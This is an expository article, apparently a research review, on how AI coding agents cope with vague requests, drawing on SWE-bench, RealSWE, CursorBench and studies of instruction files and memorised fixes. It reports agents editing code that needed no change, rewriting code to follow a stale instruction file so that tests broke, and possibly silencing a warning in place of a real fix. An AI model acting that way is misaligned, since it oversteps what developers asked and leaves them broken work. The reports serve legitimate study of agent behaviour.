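# How AI coding agents handle vague requests and choose goals

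## What a vague request is and how coding agents are tested

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it judges a software task done. Developers often give an agent a request of a line or two and then leave it to work alone. A request that short leaves out details, which the agent has to infer from the surrounding code, guess, or ask the developer about. Sometimes the developer has no specific goal and wants the agent to find something worth doing.

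Three abilities matter here, and an agent can be good at one but poor at another. Goal inference is using the request and its context to work out what the requester already wants. Goal selection is deciding which problem is worth working on when nobody has set one. Execution is producing working code or a finished experiment once someone has set the goal. The best-known scores for coding agents mostly measure execution because of how researchers built the tests.

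### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools and instructions, runs it in a loop, and turns some of its text into actions. Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands are scaffolds, which many papers call harnesses.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle OpenAI's engineers built. The scaffold first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, facts about the machine such as the current folder, and finally the user's message. The model then either writes a message to the user or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

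Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists the steps the agent would likely take if asked to "fix the failing tests". It runs the test suite to see what fails, reads the error output, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. The developer named none of these steps or files. Claude Code also loads a file of project instructions, if the developer has written one, and can look at the project's recent history, so it usually has much more information than the request contains.

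The loop stops when the model requests no more tools and writes to the user instead. That message may be a report of finished work or, as Bolin notes, a follow-up question. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives the same rule for ordinary use of Claude Code, where the turn ends when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. So by default the model decides whether it has understood enough to continue. A developer can take part of that decision away from the model by stating a finishing condition, such as a web page reaching a speed score of 90 within five tries. A second model then checks the condition each time the agent tries to stop. This works well when the user can say what "done" looks like, but a vague request often leaves that out.

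### Underspecified and ambiguous requests

An underspecified request omits information that an expert would need to produce the result the requester wants. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same definition for software tasks. An ambiguous request can be read in more than one way, and it may or may not also lack information. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by outcome: each reading of an ambiguous request can lead to a complete but different answer, whereas nobody can solve an underspecified task without first getting the missing information.

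*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes ambiguous and underspecified versions of the same task. In the original, the agent must count the lines in a file. In the ambiguous version, it must produce a suitable summary of the file, which could mean a line count, a paragraph of prose or a table. The underspecified version identifies the file but omits what the agent should produce.

They did this for 48 computer tasks and ran five models in four scaffolds, three times each. The agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with full information, 25.0% when the goal was ambiguous, and 12.5% when it was missing. Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask was counted as not having finished. Some of the drop therefore comes from unanswered questions rather than bad guesses.

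In practice the two kinds overlap. Pu and colleagues file "List top customers" under missing information because the request gives no measure of "top", but it could equally be called ambiguous between revenue and number of orders. They also found that replacing a detail with a loose phrase like "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, and they suggest that deleting the detail may make the gap easier to notice. This seems slightly at odds with the *AM-Bench* results, where missing goals did more damage than ambiguous ones. The effect probably depends a lot on which detail the experimenters remove and how much of it the agent can recover elsewhere.

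*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition for puzzles. It treats a problem as a set of variables with constraints between them, some known values, and one target variable. The problem is underspecified if the known values still allow more than one value for the target. The degree of underspecification, *k*, is the size of the smallest set of further variables whose values would settle the target in every case. Suppose the target is an animal that can swim, and the candidates are shark, dolphin, penguin and turtle. Given the options of asking whether it has gills, lays eggs or has feathers, all three answers are needed to identify the animal in every case, so *k* is 3, even though the answer about gills is enough if the animal is a shark. Software requests almost never come with a complete list of variables, so the people who build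 coding tests instead ask experts whether a request seems clear.

### Three levels of task

In *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026), the Anthropic Institute described three levels of increasingly open-ended tasks that employees take on as they gain experience. At first, someone else specifies the task, for example "The export button isn't working, please fix it." Later, employees receive a goal and design the approach themselves, for example "Investigate why the network slows down under heavy load." The most senior people decide what is worth working on, answering questions such as "What should the team build next quarter?"

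Fixing the export button is mainly execution. It also takes some goal inference, because the agent has to work out what a working export would look like, and the fix may have implicit requirements, which the finished code must meet even though the request doesn't state them. For example, another program might read the exported file and break if the column order changes. The task involves no goal selection, because the user has already picked the problem.

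In the slow network example, the requester still sets the goal but leaves the method open. Execution takes much more work because the agent has to form guesses about the cause and test them. Goal inference is also harder. The literal request is for an explanation, and the agent has to judge whether the requester also wants a repair and how much disruption to a live system they would accept during the work. The agent's many choices about what to look at next are choices about how to reach the requester's goal.

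Planning a team's next quarter is an example of goal selection. The person asking has no plan in mind, so the agent can't find one through goal inference alone, though it still needs to infer what the team cares about and has the resources to do. Most of the execution comes after the team has decided what to build. Anthropic reports, based partly on internal measurements, that Claude can now find its own method for solving an underspecified problem but still has large gaps in how it chooses goals.

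These levels are separate from how vague a request is. The sentence about the export button leaves out which button it is, what happens when someone clicks it, and which browser they use, whereas someone could attach forty pages of customer data to a question about next quarter's plans.

### SWE-bench and its hidden tests

The usual test for coding agents came from GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code. Users of a project file issues there, which are bug reports or feature requests. To resolve an issue, a developer submits a proposed set of changes, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it if they accept it.

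To build the *SWE-bench* test, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests on the code before and after each fix, and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

In each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the project as it stood before the fix, and has to edit the code. Hidden tests then decide whether its code is accepted. These are automated checks that came with the human fix and that the model never sees. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. Others already pass and should continue to pass, which guards against breaking something else. The resolve rate is the share of tasks in which the model's code passes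 all the required tests.

The projects average 438,000 lines of code, while the human fix edits about 33 lines. The issues average 195 words, far more than the line or two that a developer might type to an agent. When Jimenez and colleagues published the test, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. It worked from files that a search program had picked out, without the kind of loop described above.

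Current runs use the full loop. In the setup described in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, for example, the model can run commands and edit files up to a token budget, without network access. Epoch's staff also delete the project history that postdates the issue, because it contains the human solution. The standard setting has no user, so an agent that asked what the issue meant would get no reply. It can score only by guessing and proceeding.

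Passing the tests is good evidence that a patch fixes the issue, but it is not proof. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) wrote additional tests and repaired the program that reads the test logs. They found 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had counted as passing. One task required a function to handle missing data in either of two inputs, but the original test only covered the case where both had missing data.

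### SWE-bench Verified

By 2024 OpenAI was using SWE-bench to track how much software work its models could do on their own, and its staff suspected that some tasks were impossible. One example is an issue from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, in which a user noticed that a function ignored its `copy` setting and asked whether they had missed something. It is unclear from the issue whether this behavior is a bug or intended, and what should be done about it. The maintainers decided to phase the setting out with a warning, and the hidden test required that warning word for word.

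According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company hired 93 developers with Python experience to screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, three developers to a task. The guidelines, OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, told them to imagine being an experienced engineer who has the code and the issue text and cannot ask for clarification. They rated the clarity of each issue on a four-point scale:

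- 0: the issue is well specified, and it is clear what a successful solution requires.
- 1: there are blanks to fill in, but a sensible interpretation exists.
- 2: the issue is vague, and it is unclear what a successful solution would look like.
- 3: it is almost impossible to understand the task without further information.

A second scale from 0 to 3 measured whether the hidden tests would accept all reasonable solutions. OpenAI took the most severe of the three ratings on each scale and threw out any task that scored 2 or 3 on either.

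The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks as underspecified and 61.1% as having tests that might unfairly reject valid solutions. Some tasks had both problems. These and a few other faults led to the removal of 68.3% of the sample, and OpenAI released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o had resolved 16% of the original benchmark with its best scaffold, and it resolved 33.2% of the new one. Part of that rise could come from a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the filter had removed impossible tasks.

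The 38.3% figure is less reliable than it looks because the developers often disagreed about which issues were clear. In *SPICE*, Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025) measured that agreement from OpenAI's published ratings using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Alpha for issue clarity was a little over 0.2, well below the usual minimum of 0.67. Seven software researchers on their own team rated 840 other issues over seven weeks and never reached that minimum either. The 38.3% counts every task in which at least one of three developers saw a serious gap, so with this little agreement, a typical developer working alone would have flagged fewer. The raters were also mostly new to the projects, and a maintainer might have found some of the same issues clear.

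OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard test of coding skill, by filtering out vague tasks. This was reasonable for measuring ability, since you can't judge an agent's ability by its failure on an impossible task. But the filter also removed issues that a good engineer could have clarified by asking a question or reading for an hour. Brand and Denain (2025) make a similar point in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, and add that 87% of the remaining tasks are bug fixes and that experienced engineers could finish around 90% of the tasks in under an hour. These tasks are like the Anthropic Institute's export button example, with a fairly careful bug report attached. A high resolve rate shows that an agent can complete such tasks, but not what it would do with a request that two competent people read differently. To study such requests, Vijayvargiya and colleagues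 had GPT-4o rewrite the Verified issues with much of the detail removed.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 because it found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of the 138 often-failed problems it audited (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Every frontier model it checked could also reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks, which suggests that those tasks were in the models' training data and that scores rose partly for this reason.

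OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set of longer tasks, but later withdrew that advice too, estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Underspecified prompts were again among the main faults. This time the reviewers used agents with access to each project's code to help distinguish real gaps in the prompts from those an engineer could fill by reading nearby files.

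## What real requests leave out and how much it costs

People write SWE-bench issues to a project's maintainers, often using a template that prompts them for details. Developers write to coding agents differently. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 agent sessions from more than 700 public projects. The developers had installed a tool called Entire, which saves each conversation with an agent alongside the resulting code. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code. These developers are early adopters who agreed to make their logs public, so they may not be typical.

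In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) used an earlier snapshot of 5,851 sessions to measure what people leave out of their opening requests. They then removed the same kinds of information from benchmark problems to see how much this hurt the agents' performance.

### What developers type

Kim and colleagues looked only at the first message of each session, since SWE-bench also gives the agent a single message. They kept the 1,589 messages that asked for new code or for help with a bug. More than half of these were not written by the user, including 523 plans that Claude Code had written in its planning mode. Removing all such messages left 718 requests that people had typed themselves, 427 about bugs and 291 about new features.

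The researchers based their categories of information on GitHub's default issue templates. A bug report can contain:

- a problem statement, which describes what goes wrong and includes any error message
- the desired behavior, meaning what should happen instead
- reproduction steps, which make the bug appear
- environment information, such as the operating system and software versions
- additional information, such as a link or a date.

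A feature request has only three categories. The problem statement describes the feature, the motivation explains what is currently lacking, and additional information again covers the rest.

GPT-5.4 sorted the contents of the 718 real requests and of 1,229 problems from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Of the real requests, 88% contained only a problem statement, with or without additional information, compared with 7% of the benchmark problems. The two sets differed most in how often they included desired behavior and motivation.

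| Information | Real requests containing it | Benchmark problems containing it |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs: desired behavior | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Bugs: reproduction steps | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Bugs: environment | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Bugs: additional information | 26.9% | 47.8% |
| Features: motivation | 8.9% | 96.1% |
| Features: additional information | 29.6% | 53.4% |

These requests average 1,427 characters, while the conventional benchmarks that Kim and colleagues compared average 1,672 to 2,776. Pasted error output counts as part of the problem statement, and a few long pastes can raise the average considerably. So a request can run to several paragraphs without stating the result the user wants.

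The 88% figure covers only what people typed by hand. It excludes the 523 plans that also opened coding sessions, and a plan probably contains much more detail than the request that led to it. A developer who starts in planning mode has the agent fill some of the gaps before it writes any code.

### The same tasks with less information

To study the effect of missing information, Kim and colleagues built task families. Each family has one task, one accepted fix and one set of hidden tests, but many versions of the request. Comparing success on real requests with success on benchmark issues would reveal little about this effect, because the tasks differ too.

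To make the versions, GPT-5.4 first split the original text into the categories without rewriting it. It then rephrased each part in the most common style of the typed requests, which was casual and confident and avoided "I". This let the researchers assemble any combination of categories. The method only works if the original contains every category, and 302 problems did. Another 101 bug reports lacked only environment information, which the researchers took from the machine image used for testing. After quality checks they had 381 families, 192 for bugs and 189 for features. These were somewhat harder than the problems left out. Given the original text, DeepSeek V4 Pro resolved 53.9% of them and 63.0% of the rest.

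The main benchmark uses one version from each family. About three quarters of these versions contain only the problem statement, and the rest also include the additional information, which matches the proportions in the real requests. Seven models attempted both the original and the reduced requests, three times each, in a simple scaffold with only a command line and a limit of 100 steps. The table gives resolve rates in percent and changes in percentage points.

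| Model | Original | Reduced | Change for bugs | Change for features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9 | 45.9 | −10.4 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1 | 43.5 | −9.2 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7 | 41.6 | −11.8 | −4.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1 | 44.0 | −7.6 | −2.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4 | 40.7 | −9.4 | −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1 | 36.7 | −10.2 | −0.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1 | 30.1 | −5.2 | −2.8 |

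The resolve rate fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points, or about 14% of its original level. The average drop was 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 for feature requests. This is a fairly modest loss considering how much text the researchers removed. Most of the time, the agents either didn't need the missing information or could work it out from the code.

The agents also did little extra work to make up for the missing details. Six of the seven models took more steps, but only 1.8% more on average, at 6.2% higher cost. Kim and colleagues interpret this as extra exploration that wasn't enough to recover the lost successes. The increase is so small that the agents may mostly have worked as if they had the full request.

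The models' ranking changed slightly. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth to second, passing Qwen3.7 Plus, which costs about two and a half times as much per task. Their scores on the reduced requests are within half a point of each other, so MiMo may not be ahead, but the result suggests that a lead can disappear.

### Which details matter

One of the tasks started as a bug report about Sphinx, a program that builds documentation. The GitHub user williamdes (2020), in *glossary duplicate term with a different case*, reported that a new version of Sphinx treated "MySQL" and "mysql" as duplicate glossary entries and stopped the build. The report filled in every part of the template. Kim and colleagues' method removes the parts one at a time:

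1. The additional information goes first. This is a remark that the problem began a few hours earlier, perhaps because of a new release.
2. Next is the environment: Unix, Python 3.6 and Sphinx 3.0.0.
3. Then the reproduction steps go, which are commands to download a project's documentation and build it.
4. Last is the desired behavior, where williamdes asked whether "MySQL" and "mysql" weren't different terms.

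The remaining text is the instruction "Fix the glossary duplicate-term error caused by different casing", followed by the warning. The agent now has to decide whether the two spellings should count as separate terms. The instruction is a strong hint that they should, but an agent could also make the error go away by silencing the warning.

Four of the models, two from DeepSeek and two from the MiMo family, went through this sequence on all 192 bug fixes. Removing the first three kinds of information lowered the resolve rate by only 1.8 points in total, and none of the three steps caused a statistically significant fall. Removing the desired behavior then lowered it by another 8.0 points on average, and the fall was significant for every model, ranging from 7.1 to 8.9 points. The order of removal doesn't seem to explain the larger fall, because adding the desired behavior to five different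 combinations of the other categories raised the two DeepSeek models' resolve rates every time, by 6.4 to 10.4 points.

Reproduction steps and environment information add little here, probably because the agent works on a machine where the bug already occurs, so it can look up the software versions and write its own code to trigger the failure. These details may matter more for a bug that appears only on a customer's laptop or with production data, where the user's description could be the agent's only way to find it. Desired behavior is harder to recover because the code shows what the program does now, which the user says is wrong.

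For feature requests, removing the motivation lowered scores by an average of 3.4 points. The evidence for this effect is much weaker. DeepSeek V4 Flash was the only individual model with a significant drop (7.1 points), and one of the two pooled analyses missed the usual significance threshold (*p* = 0.076). Kim and colleagues suggest that motivation adds less because a feature request already describes the desired result. An agent can build one of their examples, a `skip-checks` option for the `runserver` command in the web framework Django, without knowing why anyone wants it.

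The way Kim and colleagues prepared the SWE-Bench Pro problems may also have exaggerated the importance of desired behavior. Each problem comes with a list of requirements describing what the hidden tests check, and they merged this list into the text before splitting the text into categories. In a bug report, most of the list would fit under desired behavior, so removing that category would also remove much of the specification for the tests. In a feature request, most of the list would fit under the problem statement, which every version keeps. This could explain part of the difference between bugs and features, and separate results for the SWE-bench Verified tasks, which have no such lists, would show how much.

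Still, the advice for developers seems sound. All four models scored 3.8 to 6.1 points higher with a bug report that included the desired behavior than with one that included additional information. The desired behavior often takes only a sentence to write.

### How well the experiment represents real use

Kim and colleagues didn't test the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Opus 5, and there are now stronger ones. A better model might infer more from the same short request. The seven models they did test showed no sign of this. All lost between 10% and 16% of their original resolve rate, but they cover a narrow range of ability to extrapolate from.

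An agent succeeded only if its solution passed the original hidden tests, which can reject valid solutions even when the agent has the full issue, as in the scikit-learn example. With less information, more solutions become reasonable, but the tests accept the same ones as before. So some of the 6.4 points probably come from solutions a user would have been happy with.

Passing the tests doesn't guarantee a good result either. In the Sphinx example, the maintainer first made glossary terms case-sensitive. This fixed the reported error but broke existing references that used different capitals, and a second change had to restore them. The original report by williamdes didn't mention those references, so keeping them working was an implicit requirement, which the maintainer missed too. The benchmark uses the first change as its accepted fix, so an agent could make the same mistake and still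 pass.

The reduced requests may also be harder than typical short requests from real developers. Developers can leave out the desired behavior when it's obvious, as it is for many crashes. Kim and colleagues removed it from bug reports where the reporter had thought it worth stating. The accepted fixes for those bugs changed 82 lines on average.

Finally, the agents had one message to work from and nobody to answer questions. In the *SWE-chat* sessions, users often supplied missing details later. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in about 4.5%. Users also responded to its work with a correction, rejection or report of failure after roughly 46% of prompts. These responses include complaints about bugs, so they don't measure how often the agent misunderstood the request, but they show that users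 often continue the session after a poor first attempt. A model judge gave 87.5% of the sessions at least 50 out of 100 for overall success.

*RealSWE* is therefore best read as a measure of how often the first attempt works. A developer loses time correcting an agent's wrong guess, even if the session ends well.

### Does the wording matter?

Real requests are also worded differently from benchmark issues. About 87% of the typed requests were casual and half were commands, while 94% of the benchmark problems were formal. To test the effect of style alone, Kim and colleagues compared the original issues with rephrased versions that kept all the information. The average change was 0.0 points for bug fixes and −1.8 for feature requests, and none of the eight comparisons (four models on two kinds of task) was statistically significant.

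This helps in interpreting an earlier experiment, *Saving SWE-Bench* by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang (2025), which also turned benchmark issues into chat-style prompts based on how developers talk to agents. Kim and colleagues point out that those rewrites changed several properties of each request at once. The fall in the resolve rate then depends heavily on what the rewriting deletes. Scores may drop sharply if it often removes the description of the desired behavior, but they might barely change if it removes software versions and makes the tone more casual. Two such experiments can therefore report very different falls even if agents cope equally well with missing information in both. The same caution applies to the shortened issues in *Ambig-SWE*.

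Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, studied wording on a much larger scale, without changing any requests. They took 45,769 tasks that one agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B in the OpenHands scaffold, had attempted about five times each, and trained statistical models to predict from 54 measurements whether the agent would solve a task at least once. Of these measurements, 27 covered features of the prompt, such as its length and its number of pronouns per sentence, and others described the accepted fix or the project.

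The statistical model's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen solved task above a randomly chosen unsolved one, so guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.863 with all the measurements, 0.861 with only those of the fix and the project, and 0.599 with only those of the prompt. The agent did worst when the fix was large and scattered or the project was big.

Al-Haque and Johnson measured length and grammar, and a sentence with clear grammar can still leave out what the user wants. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the finding about desired behavior, and it fits better with the finding that style has little effect.

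Wording did seem to matter more for tasks of medium difficulty. At least one prompt measurement was among the five biggest influences on the prediction for 70.3% of these tasks, compared with 26.8% of the easiest and 6.8% of the hardest. Some of this difference may come from how Al-Haque and Johnson grouped the tasks. A task lands in the middle group when the size of the fix and the project don't push the prediction far either way, so smaller influences rank higher. Someone would have to rewrite the prompts and rerun the agent to know whether clearer wording would help with these tasks.

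### Cursor's benchmark of real sessions

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with a built-in agent, builds its CursorBench tests from its own engineers' sessions. According to *How we compare model quality in Cursor* (Jain, 2026), the company traces finished code back to the request that produced it, which gives a real prompt paired with a solution that an engineer kept. Jain argues that public benchmarks handle vague requests badly, either by rejecting valid alternatives or by adding artificial requirements until only one solution fits. Cursor instead uses agents as graders, which can in principle accept several solutions, but it then has to trust their judgment.

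According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median CursorBench prompt has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 for the public benchmarks it covers. But the tasks are much bigger, with the median solution changing 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and a multilingual version of SWE-bench.

One of the published examples shows that a short prompt can make its goal clear. An engineer complains that a program reported failure after three attempts at a job, even though the second and third succeeded. The engineer points to the relevant lines of code, mentions the logs and asks for a fix. In the terms used here, this is mostly a test of execution, because the goal is obvious and the difficulty is in finding the cause. The bug is in a separate tool that translates the code before it runs. The translated program kept the error from a failed attempt and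 reported it again after a later attempt had worked. The logs also contain unrelated warnings that could mislead the agent.

Other tasks depend more on understanding the user. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional interview with the Cursor engineer who maintains the benchmark, describes a prompt that consists of an error trace and the word "fix". In another task, the user blames the wrong part of the program, and the agent has to notice the mistake.

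CursorBench separates some models much more than public tests do. In Cursor's own runs, Opus 4.6 scored 75.8% on the multilingual SWE-bench and Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1%. On CursorBench they scored 58.2% and 36.0%, so the gap roughly doubled. Kimi K2.5 could be worse at understanding short requests, but the wider gap could also come from the larger changes in CursorBench's tasks or from earlier exposure to the public tasks in training. Unlike CursorBench, *RealSWE* can isolate the effect of missing information because it holds the task constant. Cursor also keeps most CursorBench tasks private, which helps keep them out of training data but prevents outsiders from checking them. Cursor sells its own models, too, and trains them in the same scaffold it uses for the benchmark.

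Cognition, another company that makes coding agents, has also shortened its test prompts. According to *Introducing FrontierCode*, its task descriptions are a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro and come with the project's guidelines on testing and style. The agent has to infer what the maintainer wants from the same context a human contributor would have.

CursorBench 4.0 added long tasks that target "intent understanding", alongside others such as investigation and refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does). In November 2026, Opus 5.5 had the top score on Cursor's leaderboard, 57.8%, at its highest effort setting and an average cost of $13.43 per task. At its lowest setting, it scored 43.7% at $1.17 per task. The additional work clearly helps, but the leaderboard gives only one overall score per setting, so it's impossible to tell whether it helped the model understand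 the requests better or get the code right.

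## How agents recover unstated requirements from the code

An agent given few details can still read the whole project and run the code, which probably helped the agents in *RealSWE* when Kim and colleagues shortened the requests. The project can also mislead an agent, mostly because code records what developers did but rarely why they did it.

### Reproducing the fault

An agent can run the program and try to trigger the bug to learn whether it exists, where it occurs and what the program does wrong. It can also turn the failing case into a test for its fix. *ReProAgent* (2026) describes a system that writes such tests from issue reports. Using the test results as feedback during repair raised the number of successful fixes on SWE-bench Verified from 194 to 226.

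Agents often change code that already meets the request. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and applied the accepted fix before the agent started, so the right response was to leave the code alone. The agents changed it in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. In many runs they never tried to reproduce the bug, and in others they found that it was gone but still edited the code.

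Telling the agents to reproduce the bug first didn't help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly left the code alone in 65.5% of cases, compared with 65.0% before, and GPT-5.4 mini fell from 60.5% to 47.5%. The rates rose to 80.5% and 88.5% only when the agents were also told they could stop if there was nothing to fix. But on 150 tasks where the code contained a faulty earlier fix and still needed work, this prompt increased the share in which GPT-5.4 mini wrongly changed nothing from 77.3% to 93.6%. An agent that checks for the wrong thing can miss the remaining fault and conclude that the code is already fixed.

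Even a good reproduction of a bug doesn't show what the code should do instead, and a fix can remove the symptom but break something else. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) discusses an experiment in which agents could see the benchmark's reproduction tests during the repair. Some of their patches passed those tests but failed withheld tests of behavior that had worked before.

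### Nearby code and tests

Agents can learn a project's conventions from its existing code. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, built a small web application for managing tasks and projects, and asked agents to add an endpoint, which is an address where other programs can request data. Each version of the assignment left one of six choices open, such as whether to return a task's ID as a number or as text, and the hidden tests accepted either option. When every existing endpoint used the option the agents didn't normally prefer, they adopted it in 359 of 360 trials. The agents were told to follow the existing conventions, so the result partly reflects obedience, but they had to find out for themselves what those conventions were.

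The agents relied mostly on the closest files. The new endpoint was for tasks, and the application had three endpoints for tasks and three for projects. Agents adopted a given option 96% of the time if only the task endpoints used it, compared with 4% if only the project endpoints did. When one task endpoint differed from the other two, moving it to a different file could change the adoption rate from 0% to 100%. In an inconsistent project, the agent's choice may therefore depend on which file it copies from.

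Requirements are easier to miss when no single line of code expresses them. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), a case study of moving an old system to new code, the agent carried over rules written as explicit checks in the old code. It missed a rule that depended on an optional setting, and another that used values loaded from a database at startup to protect certain codes from deletion.

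Tests show some of what the developers wanted to keep, but only the parts someone thought to check. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes a case where an agent's change passed the tests for its own task and for the next one. The developers' version had also made certain names available throughout the module, and code they added later relied on those names. When that code was added to the agent's version, 8 of 10 tests failed. Some rules aren't in the project at all. A patch can match the local style, pass every test and still break a policy that only an expert in the field would recognize (*Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches*, 2026).

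### Instruction files

Developers can also write conventions in the project's instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. Written rules are effective at changing what an agent does. In another part of Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the new endpoint had to differ from all the existing ones. Two agents succeeded in 59 of 60 trials when the request stated the rule and its priority over existing code, in 38 of 60 when it included only a code example, and never without guidance.

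It's less clear that instruction files help agents complete more tasks. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which wasn't statistically significant, and increased the cost by up to 19%. Files the agents generated themselves slightly lowered the success rate. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no measurable change for Claude Code or Codex in 288 runs.

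The agents in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* followed the instruction files. For example, they used the package manager uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But the researchers had first used a model to expand each task into a detailed description with a specification, which left little for an instruction file to add. The paper is therefore weak evidence about how useful these files are for one-line requests, where they might help more.

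Instruction files also go out of date. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the code used another. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

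Xu and Wu attribute this to the scaffold presenting the file as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority so that they don't follow instructions hidden in a web page. When one added sentence in the user's own settings told the agent to follow the code in such conflicts and report them, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%.

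That sentence would cause the opposite mistake in a team that has just adopted a new rule and hasn't updated its code yet. Agents were right to put a written rule above the code in *Precedent or Intent?* but wrong to do so in Xu and Wu's projects. Because the conflict looks the same in both cases, an agent needs other evidence to tell whether the rule or the code is out of date.

### Version history

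An agent can sometimes find evidence of unstated requirements in the project's history. Developers save their work in commits, which record a set of changes and a short message. An agent can search them to learn when a convention changed or how the maintainers handled a similar bug. *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory* (2025) describes a tool that lets agents search past commits and linked issues for clues about which files a new problem involves.

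In *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a tidier commit history helps agents repair broken code. They collected 453 large agent-written patches that had broken existing tests and split each into a series of single-purpose commits. Two other models then tried to repair the code. With the split history, one model's success rate rose from 26.9% to 31.3% and the other's from 30.8% to 36.0%. Some of this gain may have come from an automated search that also identified, for the models, the commit that had probably caused the fault. But in the run records, agents used the commits to work out what behavior a repair should preserve.

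Commit messages can be wrong or uninformative. In one of those runs, the agent kept doubting a correct repair because it conflicted with a misleading message. *Lore* (2026) gives "refactor: clean up utils" as a typical message that conveys almost nothing about why a change happened.

### Recall from training

An agent's model may also have learned about a popular open-source project in training, sometimes including the very fix it is asked to make, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. This helps with real work on such projects, although the model may have learned an older version than the one installed.

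In a test, it is easy to mistake recall for inference. If a request leaves out the desired behavior but the agent remembers what the maintainers decided, it will write the right fix and pass the hidden tests, just like an agent that worked out the answer from the code. On a company's private project, only the agent that works from the code would succeed.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, first measured how much models had memorized. They gave each model a task's ID and a few pieces of the issue, with no access to the project, then revealed more of the issue step by step. For over 65% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, every model they tested produced details that weren't in the prompt, such as which file needed changing. For over 18%, every model reproduced parts of the actual fix or its tests.

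They then disguised the projects without changing what the programs did. They renamed files, functions and classes, reordered and rewrote code near the fix, and reworded the issue. Resolve rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points across four models. GPT-5.4 mini's rate, for example, fell from 46.8% to 35.6%. Renaming caused most of the drop, while rewording the issue had almost no effect.

In one task, Django overwrites a method the user wrote with one it generates. With the familiar names, the agent searched the right folder almost at once and finished in 37 actions. With the disguised names, it took 217 actions to reach the same fix. So the agent could work out the answer from the code, but it needed nearly six times as many actions.

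Memory may not explain the whole drop. Names carry meaning, so a disguise that turns `QuerySet` into `LedgerSuite` would also confuse an engineer who had never seen Django. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4 mini. The model resolved 17.27% of them with or without the disguise. This supports the memory explanation only weakly, because the model solved 19 tasks, and a drop as steep as the earlier one would have been four or five.

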